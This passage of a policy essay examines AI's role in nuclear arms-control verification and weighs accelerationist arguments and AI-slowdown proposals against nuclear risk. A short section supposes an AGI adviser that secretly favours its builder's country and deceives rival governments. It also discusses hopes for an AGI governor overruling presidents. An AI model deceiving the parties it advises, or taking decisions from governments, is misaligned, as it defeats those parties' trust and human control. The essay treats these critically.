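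Treaty terms may separate the two uses better than the technology can. For example, a treaty could require each side to mark its mobile launchers and show them to satellites at base, but let crews remove the markings and hide once on patrol. The other side could then count the launchers without being able to follow them.

### Checking a treaty from orbit

States have long used their own satellites, radars and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, to check compliance with treaties. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few US-Soviet treaties had no other verification measures. New START also allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but the Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that Russia, China and the United States will admit one another's inspectors soon.

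Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose a replacement that relies on "cooperative technical means", in which each country actively helps the other's satellites to see its weapons. The Federation, where Korda works, put the idea forward again in February 2026, when New START expired. The United States and Russia would first recommit to the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data on their weapons and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. A check on nuclear bombers would then go roughly like this:

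1. Radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, take images of the air bases that the other country has declared.
2. An AI program finds the aircraft in the images, sorts them by type and counts the bombers.
3. When the sky clears, the system directs a sharper optical satellite to read identification codes painted on the bombers.
4. Human inspectors compare the codes with the owner's declaration.
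5. If something doesn't match, the inspecting country takes it to a joint commission, similar to the one under New START, and asks for an explanation.

The inspecting country would choose a missile silo and a time, and the owner would open the silo door while a satellite passed overhead. To let satellites count warheads, the owner would remove the cover from a missile's front section to expose the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. At storage sites, an AI program would compare successive radar images for signs of disturbed ground. The owner could make this easier by laying metal chains across the access roads, because a truck would shift them but the wind would not.

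AI plays a fairly modest part in verification. It counts aircraft and flags changes, but much of the confidence comes from what the weapons' owner does, such as opening silo doors and painting codes.

Some evidence suggests that remote monitoring can rule out large treaty violations but not small ones. Both superpowers observed the SALT II treaty until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified it and no inspectors visited. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. But it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

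*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argues that good verification helps governments avoid planning for the worst case. An approximate count may be enough for that. A country that knows its rival has between 1,500 and 1,600 deployed warheads has much less reason to expand its own arsenal than a country that can't rule out 3,000.

### How a rival could cheat, and what would count as proof

Satellites can't tell a real warhead from a decoy of the same shape, so counting the re-entry vehicles on a missile gives only an upper limit on its warheads. That limit is still useful because a state gains little by pretending to have more warheads than it does. Silos are harder to check because an owner could put an inflatable object inside to make a loaded silo look empty or an empty one look loaded. Morić and Korda accept that some small-scale cheating would succeed. They expect large-scale cheating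 to become harder to hide as the number of satellites grows, because such cheating would need more and more secret buildings, vehicles and crews.

AI may also fail to recognise rare or secret weapons, because it learns from labelled examples and few exist for them. A program trained to recognise Russian bombers may be little help with Chinese missile trucks, and there are no examples of a new type of launcher at first. The country that owns the weapons could supply labelled images, but it would then control what the program learned to recognise. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) calls for analysts to be more sceptical of the AI that analyses satellite images, and warns about deliberate attacks on it. For instance, a cheating state might look for a paint pattern that makes the program mistake a bomber for a transport plane.

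Nobody can yet explain an AI model's reasoning well enough for experts from rival countries to accept it as proof. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves. Their example comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that could distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads gave off, and both governments could understand the physics and test the equipment.

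This matters less if the program only tells inspectors where to look. An accusation would then rest on the photograph, which the accused country could also examine. But the best photographs are often secret. Morić and Korda favour commercial images because governments can publish them without revealing what their own satellites can do, though these images are not always sharp enough. In one commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, five visible bumps could be missile canisters or seals that keep water out. Human review also can't catch what the program misses, because nobody looks at an image that raised no alarm.

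### Why 99 percent accuracy is not enough

Suppose satellites check 200 sites every day, which makes 73,000 checks a year, and five of those checks show a real violation. An AI program raises an alarm for 99 percent of violations and 1 percent of innocent images. It will probably catch all five violations but also raise about 730 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 will be real.

| Method | Real violations caught in a year | False alarms in a year |
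|---|---|---|
| Program that is 99% accurate | About 5 | About 730 |
| Program that is 99.9% accurate | About 5 | About 73 |
| 99% accurate program, then people who dismiss 99% of its false alarms | About 5 | About 7 |

Even in the last row, which assumes the human reviewers never dismiss a real violation, more than half of the remaining accusations are false. If the other country is not cheating, every accusation is false. A government that keeps receiving false accusations may conclude that its rival wants an excuse to leave the treaty.

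Repeated checks can reduce false alarms. If false alarms on different days were independent, requiring an alarm on two days in a row would cut them from 730 to about seven without any human review. But snow or roadworks might cause the same mistake every day for a week, and some violations take less than a day. Loading one large Russian missile into its silo, for example, takes about 12 hours. Morić and Korda would therefore look for inconsistencies over a long period, such as a silo that seems to need maintenance far more often than the others, and would treat a refusal to explain as a better sign of cheating than any single image. The commission that hears disputes may matter as much for trust as the program's accuracy.

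### Hotlines, negotiations and forecasts

AI could also help governments communicate in a crisis by translating messages within seconds, warning that a phrase sounds more threatening in the other language, or comparing a leader's statement with earlier ones. These would help, but translation is seldom the main problem with hotlines. Some participants in the 2024 survey noted that states have ignored existing hotlines, and worried that a government might use a new one to spread false information.

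AI could look for trades that negotiators have overlooked. Suppose the United States and Russia are negotiating over short-range nuclear weapons and missile defence. Getting its way on short-range weapons is worth 80 points to the United States and 20 to Russia, while missile defence is worth 20 to the United States and 80 to Russia. Splitting both issues evenly gives each side 50 points, but if each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 80. Experienced negotiators already look for such trades, but often fail to find them because each side hides what it values most. An AI mediator could do better if both sides told it the truth, which they would do only if they trusted it not to pass the information on.

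Experiments provide little support for using today's models in this way. The models in Payne's simulated crises never made a concession, and those that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their advice when asked the same question again. But both experiments used models to lead or advise one side, and a model instructed to mediate might behave differently.

A system that could warn of a rising risk of nuclear use would give leaders time to calm a crisis, but its accuracy would also be hard to judge. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study with skilled forecasters and nuclear experts, notes that there are too few cases of nuclear use to calibrate anyone's forecasts. This would apply even to an AI with an excellent record on elections and prices. AI could be more useful for forecasting events that happen often enough for its forecasts to be scored,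 such as border clashes or missile tests.

### Why would a rival trust an AI adviser?

The tools described so far leave the evidence and the decisions with people. Macias goes much further and hopes for an AGI whose advice hostile states would accept because it has no nation of its own. But whoever builds the AGI also tries to choose its goals. Suppose an American AGI tells Moscow that a new American missile shield could never stop a Russian retaliation. This would be valuable news if the AGI were impartial and right, but an AGI that secretly favoured the United States might give the same advice, so Moscow couldn't tell from the advice alone whether to trust it.

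Making the adviser more intelligent doesn't solve this and may make it worse, because a more capable system could deceive more skilfully. Both sides trusted the neutron detector because they could test and understand it, which is much harder to do with a system more capable than the people testing it.

The countries could instead each build an adviser and compare the answers. If a Russian and an American system both concluded that a treaty left each side able to retaliate, that would be some evidence that it did. But the two systems might make the same mistakes if they were trained on much the same public material, and on disputed questions each might favor its own government. A jointly built system would avoid some of the suspicion of bias, but the two countries would have to share technology that each may regard as decisive, and countries that trusted each other that much would have less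 need of the adviser.

A more promising approach is to use AI for proposals that people can check. A government can judge whether a treaty clause serves its interests without trusting whoever wrote it. Russian analysts could likewise test an American calculation that Russia would still have 200 warheads able to reach their targets after a first strike. An AI adviser could be useful in this way without governments having to defer to it. But this would not provide what Macias needs most, which is advice that leaders follow when they can't verify it themselves. An AGI governor would require still more trust, because governments would have to give it power over their weapons before seeing how it used that power.

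### Six policies that could halve the risk

The 2024 survey also covered more ordinary measures. Williams and colleagues asked participants how much each of six policies would reduce the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and how likely governments were to adopt it. About 95 experts and 37 superforecasters answered the questions about risk.

- A crisis communications network would give the leaders of all nuclear states a secure line to one another, able to withstand cyberattacks and physical damage.
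- In a failsafe review, each nuclear state would look for ways its own systems could cause an accidental launch or a false belief that it was under attack, and plan how to prevent them.
- For the AI policy, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would agree on how to judge the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and suspend the most dangerous uses.
- The test-ban treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, would finally enter into force.
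- A new treaty would ban the production of fissile material for weapons.
- The United States would end "sole authority", under which a president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval.

| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
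| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Test-ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of US sole authority | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Fissile material treaty | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

All the figures are medians. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' separate estimates would combine to cut the risk by about 65 percent, so their answer of 50 percent suggests they expected some overlap. With all six in place, the median expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2045 would fall from 5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

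None of these policies requires AI, and one restricts it. Supporters of the communications network often mentioned the Cuban missile crisis, when slow and uncertain messages added to the danger. Critics of failsafe reviews said accidents are only a small part of nuclear risk and that states already review their own systems. Ending sole authority was the most controversial of the six, and 8 percent of experts thought it would increase the risk, partly because it could slow an American response.

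The low chances of adoption are the main problem. A policy that would cut the risk by 25 percent but has a 15 percent chance of adoption reduces it by less than 4 percent on average. When the experts assumed that a non-profit group had $500 million to promote the policy, their median estimate of the chance of adoption rose from 15 to 25 percent for the communications network and from 15 to 30 percent for failsafe reviews. Regular high-level nuclear talks between the United States and China seemed more likely to be adopted. The median expert gave them a 45 percent chance of adoption and thought they would cut the risk by 25 percent, though only ten experts answered. The leaders who met in Shenzhen in November 2026 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the policy in the survey required regular meetings of senior officials.

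These estimates are opinions. Most participants lived in the United States, Western Europe or South Asia, and very few had direct experience of Russia or China. Experts with longer careers expected the policies to help less. The list of policies also favoured restraint, so it did little to test the view that stronger arsenals make war less likely.

Still, the survey gives a rough idea of what ordinary policy might achieve. Halving the risk of large wars would reduce the working figure for existential risk from 0.004 to 0.002 percent a year, if the same share of those wars caused permanent ruin. Under the timing rule, with AI risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best wait for superintelligence would then be about seven years longer. These policies would make waiting safer, which gives people who want to slow AI a particular reason to support them.

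### How much of this needs frontier AI?

Remote verification needs some AI, because satellites produce more images than people can examine. But narrow programs can examine much of the imagery. Morić and Korda show such a program sorting and counting the aircraft at a Russian air base in radar images from 2020.

*A shoebox-sized satellite could expose hidden nuclear weapons in space* (Conover, 2026) describes a possible way to enforce the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which nobody has had a good way to check. High-energy protons in the radiation belt around the Earth would strike the uranium in a hidden warhead and release neutrons, which a small satellite nearby could detect. In simulations, detection took about a week at a distance of 4 kilometres, according to Skai's *Δορυφόρος μεγέθους κουτιού παπουτσιών μπορεί να ανιχνεύει κρυφά πυρηνικά όπλα στο Διάστημα*. Thomas González Roberts,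 a spaceflight expert at Georgia Tech, warned that approaching so closely could alarm the other satellite's owner, and thought the method would work best as part of an agreed inspection system.

*Deferred Verification* discusses an approach from the United Nations' disarmament research institute that avoids inspecting secret sites. A state would divide its territory into an open part and a closed part containing its weapons complex. It would declare exactly how much fissile material the closed part held. Inspectors would work only in the open part and would check the declaration later, as material left the closed part.

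More capable AI might invent a way to confirm that an object is a real warhead without revealing the design, which would fill one of the biggest gaps in satellite monitoring. It might also find treaty terms that nobody has thought of. Either would help, but a government would still have to sign the treaty or let its rival use the new method.

Governments currently lack willingness more than technology. Russian officials say they will not discuss arms control separately from the wider relationship with the United States. China suspended talks in 2024 over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. The United States has cut funding for some of the offices that would negotiate and carry out a new agreement. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, warns that future negotiators may lose the skills they need while arms control is stalled. Panda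 recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, so that it is ready when one comes.

Most of the benefits that people can describe in any detail therefore need either no AI or existing AI. A slowdown that applied only to frontier AI and spared narrow tools would delay few of them. The main exception is Macias's hope that a superintelligence would change what governments want, or take the decision away from them. Better satellites and hotlines are not evidence for that hope, because they work by giving human leaders information they can check.

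## What other reasons do accelerationists give, and do they need the nuclear argument?

Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI, or technology in general, as fast as possible. Fear of nuclear war led Macias to a version of this view, but the best-known accelerationists start from other reasons. The nuclear argument would support some of their positions and create problems for others. Bostrom makes a more careful case for haste, based on the lives of people alive today, but he stops well short of calling for maximum speed.

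### Growth as a good in itself

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Two writers calling themselves Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out its principles that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a computer hardware company. The two writers start from a theory in physics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture energy and release it as heat. Living things do this well, especially intelligent ones. The writers, who have no special loyalty to biological life, conclude that people should help this process along by creating more intelligence and using more energy.

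The investor Marc Andreessen names both writers among his "patron saints" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He wants intelligence and energy to increase each other without limit. He also wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000.

Someone with these values has a reason to fear nuclear war more than a hostile AI, because a ruined civilisation uses little energy, while an AI that had replaced humanity might use far more than people ever did. Macias's distinction between a "killer" and a "replacer" matters much more to them than to anyone who cares about human beings. But e/acc doesn't need the nuclear argument, because its supporters would want faster growth even if nobody had nuclear weapons.

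Its weak point is the step from physics to ethics. A forest fire also turns stored energy into heat, and nobody thinks that makes it good. Even if only growth mattered, a civilisation that could expand for millions of years would lose almost none of that growth by starting ten years late, but it could lose all of it if its first superintelligence went wrong and then destroyed itself.

### Andreessen on the cost of caution

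Andreessen's own argument is mainly about the benefits that caution postpones. He thinks AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and calls deaths that result from slowing it "a form of murder". He criticizes the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. In his view, this rule prevented the wide use of nuclear power and would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire.

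Andreessen has kept to this position. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a June conversation, he argues that many of the biggest barriers to progress are regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. By then he was also on a science and technology council advising the US president, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026). His firm invests in technology companies, so he has a financial interest in light regulation, though that doesn't make him wrong.

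He doesn't use nuclear danger in his case, and he would find it hard to add. He lists "existential risk" as one name for what he considers a demoralisation campaign against technology. He also quotes with approval an American official who in 1953 called nuclear weapons the country's main shield. The history of those weapons fits badly with his claim that more technology can solve any material problem, because arsenals fell mostly through treaties and the end of the Cold War.

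Fortune (2023) answered his point about lost lives by asking about the lives that AI could end. About 62 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths. But if the delay also lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, it would save about 82 million lives on average. So even someone who counts only deaths among people now alive could favour waiting, as long as safety research makes enough progress. A slowdown aimed at the most capable general systems also need not affect much of medical AI, which is narrower.

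### The race with China

Andreessen gave a geopolitical argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that China's development of AI is probably the scariest AI risk, because the Chinese Communist Party would not confine its use of AI to China. Many people who have no interest in e/acc share this fear. If an authoritarian state got superintelligence first, it might impose its system on everyone else, perhaps permanently.

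Nuclear risk weakens this argument in two ways. Speeding up strengthens a rival's motive to attack before the leader's AI is finished. Nuclear weapons also make coming second less disastrous. As long as China can retaliate after a first strike, an American government with better AI can't simply dictate terms to it, and the same is true in reverse. The fear of losing everything makes most sense if AI can destroy a country's ability to retaliate, which still looks very difficult.

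The argument for beating China also concerns relative speed. If the United States is a year ahead and both countries stop for two years, it will still be about a year ahead. Wanting to beat China is a reason to reject a one-sided pause, but not a pause that both countries keep and can verify. Whether they could verify it is a harder question. A country with a lead can also use part of it to work on safety, but the lead may be small. Bostrom thinks the gap between the leading developers is only a few months.

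### Thiel's fear of a world government

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, worries that trying to prevent a catastrophe could lead to something worse. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he argued that frightened people might accept a world government because it promised them peace and safety. To stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, that government would have to watch every computer. The same argument was the main idea of four private lectures he gave in San Francisco that September and October on the Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy.

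According to press reports of the lectures, Thiel named Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of someone who might now play the Antichrist's part. Yudkowsky, a writer, expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants a global ban on advanced AI. Thiel opposes stagnation and central control more than he champions maximum speed, but his argument gives accelerationists a reason to resist any strong international limit.

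Thiel's argument gives accelerationists no reason to stress nuclear war. He treats nuclear fear as an early case of people using the threat of catastrophe to justify world government, because some atomic scientists argued in the 1940s that the choice was "one world or none". Making nuclear war look more frightening strengthens the case for the global authority he dreads. His view also clashes with Macias's, because an AGI governor able to overrule presidents and generals would be very close to Thiel's world tyrant, however well it kept the peace.

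The danger of global tyranny is real enough that Bostrom includes it in his list of ways a pause could go wrong. A commenter on Bostrom's paper replied that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without a global tyranny, and that large data centres are no harder to control. That is a good answer for a pause of a few years, since international inspectors have visited civilian nuclear sites for decades without gaining the power to govern. It is weaker for a very long pause. If chips and algorithms kept improving until someone could build a dangerous AI on a home computer, enforcement would require far more intrusive surveillance. Developing AI quickly does not protect against tyranny either, since whoever controlled the first superintelligence might be able to rule without a world government.

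### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The disease is mainly ageing. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which in his paper means counting only the interests of people who already exist, so future generations matter only where someone now alive cares about them. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

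His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

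(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom's timing model matters more. The table gives some of its best waits.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
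|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These launches are far more dangerous than those under the rule that counts only existential catastrophes. After the 9.4-year wait, the chance that AI kills everyone is still about 19 percent. Other assumptions change the dates but not the overall result. In the same case, giving less weight to later years of life lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years.

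The best date also differs from person to person. Under the same formula, with AI risk starting at 50 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about 13 years, while someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually mean launching earlier, because the old and the sick have the least time left.

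### Ordinary death against nuclear death

Nuclear war adds little to the 2.5 percent yearly risk of death in Bostrom's model. Wagner's figure for the chance of a nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year. If such a war killed 40 percent of humanity, about the toll in the second-largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, the average person's yearly risk of dying in one would be 0.2 percent, less than a tenth of the ordinary risk.

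Adding this 0.2 percent to the formula shortens the 9.4-year wait by about seven months. If nuclear war were the only cause of death, the best wait would be more than 30 years. Similarly, in the simplest model, a superintelligence that ended nuclear war but did nothing about ageing or disease would raise life expectancy from about 37 years to 40, and the highest acceptable risk from AI would be about 7 percent rather than 97.

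The 2.5 percent is too high for short delays. Bostrom's formula spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people die old, and only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies in a given year. Using 0.8 percent lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 19. On his other assumptions, the right answer is between 9.4 and 19 years, because the death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age. Nuclear war matters more relative to the lower figure, but including it would still bring the launch forward by only about two years.

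In a comment, Bostrom says that a big nuclear war would matter a great deal to people now alive even if humanity later recovered. He is right, and this makes the nuclear argument somewhat stronger from his perspective than from one that counts only permanent ruin. He adds that if people somehow became safe both individually and collectively, the same perspective would favour much slower and more cautious AI development.

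### Why longer lives justify more risk than riches

The economist Charles Jones also found that the case for taking large risks depends mainly on the prospect of longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when the benefits of AI would justify a chance of human extinction. The figures here come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

In one of his models, a planner decides whether to adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The answer again depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If another dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the planner should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. If it is worth an eighth as much, the limit is 1.9 percent. Even immediate, infinite wealth would raise these limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent,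 because people can gain only so much from money.

The limits rise sharply if AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent:

| Value of another dollar to someone twice as rich | Tolerable extinction risk, faster growth only | Tolerable extinction risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| An eighth as much | 1.9% | 26.5% |

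Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". A person cares about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. Extra years of life also lose value more slowly than extra dollars do.

Ending nuclear war would also count as a fall in mortality. If the death rate without AI included Wagner's 0.2 percent, and AI removed only that part, the 4.9 percent limit would rise to about 14 percent. That is a substantial rise, but less than half the rise from halving ordinary mortality. However, the planner in this model can only accept the AI or refuse it forever. Jones notes that delaying until the risk is lower may be better, and a 14 percent limit is no reason to accept a 14 percent risk today if it could be 5 percent in a few years.

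### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom's case for speed includes a pause, because he expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists. In his fuller model, this fastest period lasts only weeks or months. Safety research then stays fairly fast for about a year, continues at roughly its pre-AGI pace for several years, and finally becomes very slow.

In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Doubling the ordinary death rate during the pause shortens the best waiting time only modestly, and Wagner's nuclear risk would raise the death rate by much less. In another version, developers test the system repeatedly, launching sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

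This is good advice for a developer with no rivals. But if developers race to AGI, several may arrive together, each afraid to be the one that stops, so the first half of the plan can undermine the second. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might jointly suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. He also warns that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, so it would be a mistake to cite the 97 percent threshold as a recommendation.

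### Killing 97 percent to extend the lives of the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter on the paper noted that the model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people and lets the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would consider that plan monstrous, yet the gamble is arguably worse, because the plan leaves survivors who could have descendants.

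Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology continue, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

The reply addresses the 97 percent figure but not the more cautious results. In the model, a launch with a 19 percent risk is equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people for the benefit of the others. The distinction between killing and letting technology continue also helps little, since a company that launches a superintelligence is doing something to people who never agreed to it. This differs from surgery, which a patient can consent to, because nobody can consent on behalf of eight billion people.

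Another reader pointed out that the benefits might go only to the rich. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, the world's average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. In the model, everyone benefits, but whether that happens depends on politics as much as on medicine.

### Could medicine do it without superintelligence?

Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing would make waiting much less harmful. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. Most people now alive could still expect to see it, and the wait would harm them no more than a ten-year wait would at present.

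A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that he models progress in AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The main results assume that it does not happen. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considers this another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

He is probably right not to count on a cure for ageing. But even a modest chance of one makes waiting more attractive, and narrow AI for biology could raise that chance without anyone building a superintelligence. Anyone persuaded by his argument therefore has a reason to fund longevity research heavily, whatever they think about the pace of general AI.

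### What changes when future people count

Many commenters objected most to leaving out future generations, as the person-affecting view does. One compared that view to a sociopath's outlook. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the view as a whole, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible ethics. Another commenter defended him, arguing that people's spending and falling birth rates suggest most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants.

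Even a little concern for the future changes the result a lot. One reader rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With AI risk starting at 20 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, the best delay before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008. A parent who would make that sacrifice for their children and grandchildren should reject launching after eight months.

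Someone who cares mainly about the long future should be even more patient. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside reply to accelerationists in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that a delay would lose very little of the long-term future compared with extinction. Suppose humanity could last a million years, like a typical mammal species. A ten-year delay would then lose one part in 100,000 of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

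Jones seems to find the opposite, but he again compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. When he gives the future almost full weight and assumes AI halves the death rate, the tolerable extinction risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation also lives longer. A planner who can wait would give up those longer lives only during the delay, and could still secure them for all later generations by launching a safer AI.

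On the long-term view, delay still has one serious drawback, which is that some other catastrophe might ruin the future first. At the working figure of 0.004 percent a year, the nuclear risk over ten years is 0.04 percent, and the expected loss from it is about 40 times the loss from the decade of delay itself. Accelerationists who appeal to the distant future therefore need the nuclear argument, or a similar one about engineered pandemics, far more than those who appeal to the lives of people today.

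## What would slowing AI gain, and what would it cost in nuclear risk?

People who want to slow AI disagree about how long the delay should last and who should enforce it. Some want a company to postpone one training run by a few weeks, while others want every government to ban superintelligence until scientists know how to control it. A longer delay means more years of nuclear risk and needs stronger enforcement, which could lead to war.

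### Proposals from six weeks to no end date

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first stage of training, for the company's next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January so that it could improve security and alignment. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

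The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, sets out four stronger options for the US government:

- A temporary pause would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training new models.
- Minimum shares would reserve, for example, 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so anyone who passed off ordinary development as safety research would be giving it away to competitors.
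- A lag would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A risk limit would cap the existential risk from each company at, say, 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

The Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year this way before China caught up. An international agreement might gain years or even decades. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the Project's plan for one, in which the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years.

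Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban with no end date, because they expect any superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone.

### The nuclear price of each delay

The table assumes that each year of these delays carries a 0.24 percent risk of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people, the rate implied by the median expert's forecast. The last column assumes that one in 50 such wars would be irreversible.

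| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Length of delay | Chance of a large nuclear war | Chance of permanent ruin from one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | 6 weeks | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| US pacing | US government | 1 year | 0.24% | 0.005% |
| Joint pause | United States and China | 2 years | 0.48% | 0.01% |
| Long pause, such as Wagner's extra decade | Allied governments or a treaty | 10 years | 2.4% | 0.05% |
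| Global ban | Nearly every government | 50 years, as an example | 11% | 0.24% |

As with the timing rule, the full price applies only if a superintelligence would have ended nuclear danger.

At this rate, a year of nuclear risk means at least 24,000 deaths on average, in addition to the chance of permanent ruin. But a year's delay would break even on existential risk if it reduced the existential risk from AI by only about 0.005 percentage points.

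At this rate, the chance of a large nuclear war exceeds 50% after about 290 years, so Macias's demand for another way out of the nuclear age does apply to an open-ended ban.

### How much the proposals would really delay AI

Postponing a training run by six weeks delays superintelligence by less than that, because the company's researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that in the AI Futures Project's model the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. At 0.24 percent a year, the chance of a large nuclear war in two and a half days is about 1 in 60,000. Nuclear risk is therefore almost no reason to oppose Anthropic's delay, but the delay can't do much good either unless the company uses the six weeks for unusually productive safety work.

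Waiting periods would delay superintelligence more. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both rules using the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The added nuclear risk from the 60-day rule is about 0.08 percent.

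In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). His own waiting period would provide only about four months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic has offered to slow to 85 when it should stop the car.

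### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan examines what a government could achieve with a year's delay if it used the time well. In his model, a regulator promises a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. It also promises a deadline, which represents a rival's progress and requires every advance to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody knows.

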